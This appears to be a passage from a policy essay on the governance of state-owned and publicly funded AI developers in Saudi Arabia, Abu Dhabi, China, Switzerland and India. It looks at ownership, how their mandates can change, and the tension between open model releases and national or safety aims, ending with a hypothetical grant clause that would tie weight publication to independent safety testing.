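Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has since bought 49% of HUMAIN, leaving PIF with 51%. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets. Saudi law generally requires at least two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, so Aramco could block a change if its votes match its shareholding. But the state controls Aramco too. Private investors held only about 2.5% of Aramco after its share sale in 2024. If they still do, they indirectly own about 1.2% of HUMAIN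 (2.5% of 49%).

Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), says the deal may mean that Saudi Arabia is combining its energy, money and computing in one national industry, or that HUMAIN is struggling to attract private capital. In either case, HUMAIN now depends on Aramco as an owner, a funder and a customer.

The mandate may also shift with PIF's plans. Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities* links the purchase to the fund's 2026–2030 strategy, which aims to develop the Saudi economy and involve more private companies. PIF's board oversees that strategy, and no outside body has to approve a new one.

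### Beijing, Switzerland and India

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with support from China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. It aims to do long-term basic research and bring universities and companies together. It is a non-profit, apparently registered as a "private non-enterprise unit", a Chinese form without shareholders. Such a body needs approval from its supervising department and the registry to change its articles. Under Beijing's 2018 rules, research institutes of this kind may own the results of city-funded work and decide how to use them, so BAAI publishes its models by choice.

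Apertus is an open language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. The project has no legal entity of its own. Its mandate comes from the federal act that governs both universities. The act assigns them teaching, research and public service but does not mention language models. The universities chose to publish the weights, the training code and details of the data.

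The Swiss act is harder for a government to rewrite than Abu Dhabi's. Any amendment has to pass Parliament, and 50,000 citizens can then demand a referendum on it. In 1969, voters rejected a new law on the federal universities in such a referendum. The Swiss constitution also guarantees freedom of research, but not funding, and the universities' current support for the wider AI initiative runs only to 2028.

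India's BharatGen, launched in September 2024, builds models that handle text, speech and images in Indian languages. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads it through a non-profit company that the institute hosts. Under India's Companies Act of 2013, such a company cannot pay dividends and needs the central government's approval to change its articles. The government, which is also the main funder, can therefore block a change to the company's purpose. Citizens may be able to obtain the grant terms under India's freedom of information law, which covers bodies that the government substantially finances.

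| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses its leaders | Known money | Duty to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Single-owner company under a public council | The Executive Council's chairman appoints the parent council's board | $300 million for the Falcon Foundation | None in the 2020 law |
| HUMAIN | Company owned by PIF and Aramco | The owners, with the Crown Prince as chairman | About $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco in 2026 | None announced |
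| BAAI | Non-profit without shareholders | Its articles decide, with the city as a main backer | City and national grants | None in Beijing's 2018 rules |
| Apertus | Project of two public universities | The Swiss government appoints their presidents and supervisory board | About CHF 20 million for the wider initiative, plus computing | None in the federal act |
| BharatGen | Project run through a non-profit company | The company's governing body, with the host institute | ₹2.35 billion, then roughly ₹10 billion more | An announced aim, binding only if the grant terms include it |

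### When a sponsor falls

On 24 November 2026 China's anti-corruption watchdog announced an investigation into Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party chief, who had put AI at the centre of the city's economic strategy. Soon afterwards StepFun and Infinigence, which provides computing power to AI developers, halted their plans to list in Hong Kong. The Reuters report, carried by Business Standard as *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, relies on two unnamed people.

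Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor, had supported both companies and become a shareholder in StepFun. The securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* reports that these include investments by the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which belongs to the same state investor.

The watchdog has not disclosed its allegations against Chen or said whether they concern technology. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by either company, and the fund replied that some of the information "did not reflect the actual situation". Approvals for AI listings had already slowed before the investigation, so StepFun might have had to wait anyway.

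If the report is right, StepFun lost access to the stock market without any change to its articles or any shareholder vote. It also has fewer other ways to raise money. Fortune reports that in April the state planning agency told StepFun, Moonshot and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance. MiniMax signed a cooperation agreement with the same Shanghai investor in 2024 but listed before Chen fell.

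This kind of exposure is now common in China. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data cited by Fortune.

### New ministers and competing aims

A mandate can also change without a scandal. A minister can redirect a grant-funded body with a letter, as happened to the Alan Turing Institute. In Abu Dhabi, the ruler created a second AI council and appointed its members himself. According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*, the new council is responsible for policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, which overlaps with the older council's work. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) suggests that this moved AI policy closer to the ruler. The Technology Innovation Institute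 kept developing Falcon models, so the practical effect on the institute is hard to judge.

A mandate can include both open science and national advantage, and the two can conflict. In October 2026 the institute launched Falcon-Emirati, a model for the local Arabic dialect. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages and read* reports that the institute's officials spoke of sovereign capability and freedom to set the country's own priorities, and that the public will use the model through a chat platform. A month later, in WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), the institute's chief AI researcher stressed the value of sharing models. The two aims are compatible for a dialect model that rivals have little reason to copy. But if a future model were good at finding weaknesses in power grids, the 2020 law would give no guidance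 on which aim should prevail.

Releasing open models sometimes serves the national aim. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in The Wire China that China's national AI fund invests to make the country self-sufficient. If developers around the world build on DeepSeek's open models, and those models run best on Chinese chips, demand for the chips grows. A state that wants self-sufficiency will support open weights as long as they help sell its chips.

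Other governments can also interfere with open science. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it, even though BAAI is a non-profit that releases open models. BAAI objected to the listing.

### Does public ownership serve the public?

Supporters of public ownership argue that private investors need a return and will press a developer to release models early, while a state can accept losses to benefit the public. Apertus and BharatGen lend this argument some support. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, many with too few speakers to attract a commercial developer, and its makers published far more about their training data than most companies do. BharatGen's work on Indian languages has a similar justification.

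HUMAIN is a problem for this argument because it faces commercial pressure despite being state-owned. Aramco expects attractive margins from its investment. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company "needs to be listed" within three to four years, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). Once it is listed, its managers may have to satisfy both a government and public shareholders.

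Critics reply that public ownership replaces investors' demands with a government's. StepFun's halted listing supports this view, since the company's fortunes seem to have depended partly on one official's career. Zhang adds that a government with a stake in an AI developer has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company over safety or competition. This problem is serious at HUMAIN, where the prime minister would be restraining a company he chairs, but smaller for Apertus, because the Swiss government does not stand to profit from the model.

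The critics are mostly right about ownership itself. The constitutional guarantee of free research and the difficulty of changing the federal act protect Apertus's researchers, but a government could own a developer without providing either. These protections do not make the researchers put safety first, and they would also protect a university that published a dangerous model in the name of open science.

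A developer can ask for better terms when it takes public money. Suppose a British ministry offers Larkfield £20 million to train an open model. The grant agreement could borrow the ten German researchers' rule, which requires the developer to publish the weights unless an independent tester finds a serious danger. It could also let a named safety institute enforce the rule and refuse changes to it. A new minister could then refuse to pay for the next model, but could not agree with Larkfield to skip the test on this one without the institute's consent. If the ministry wanted shares instead, Larkfield would need the rule in its articles and a guardian's share to protect the rule, because the ministry might later sell its stake to someone with no interest in safety.
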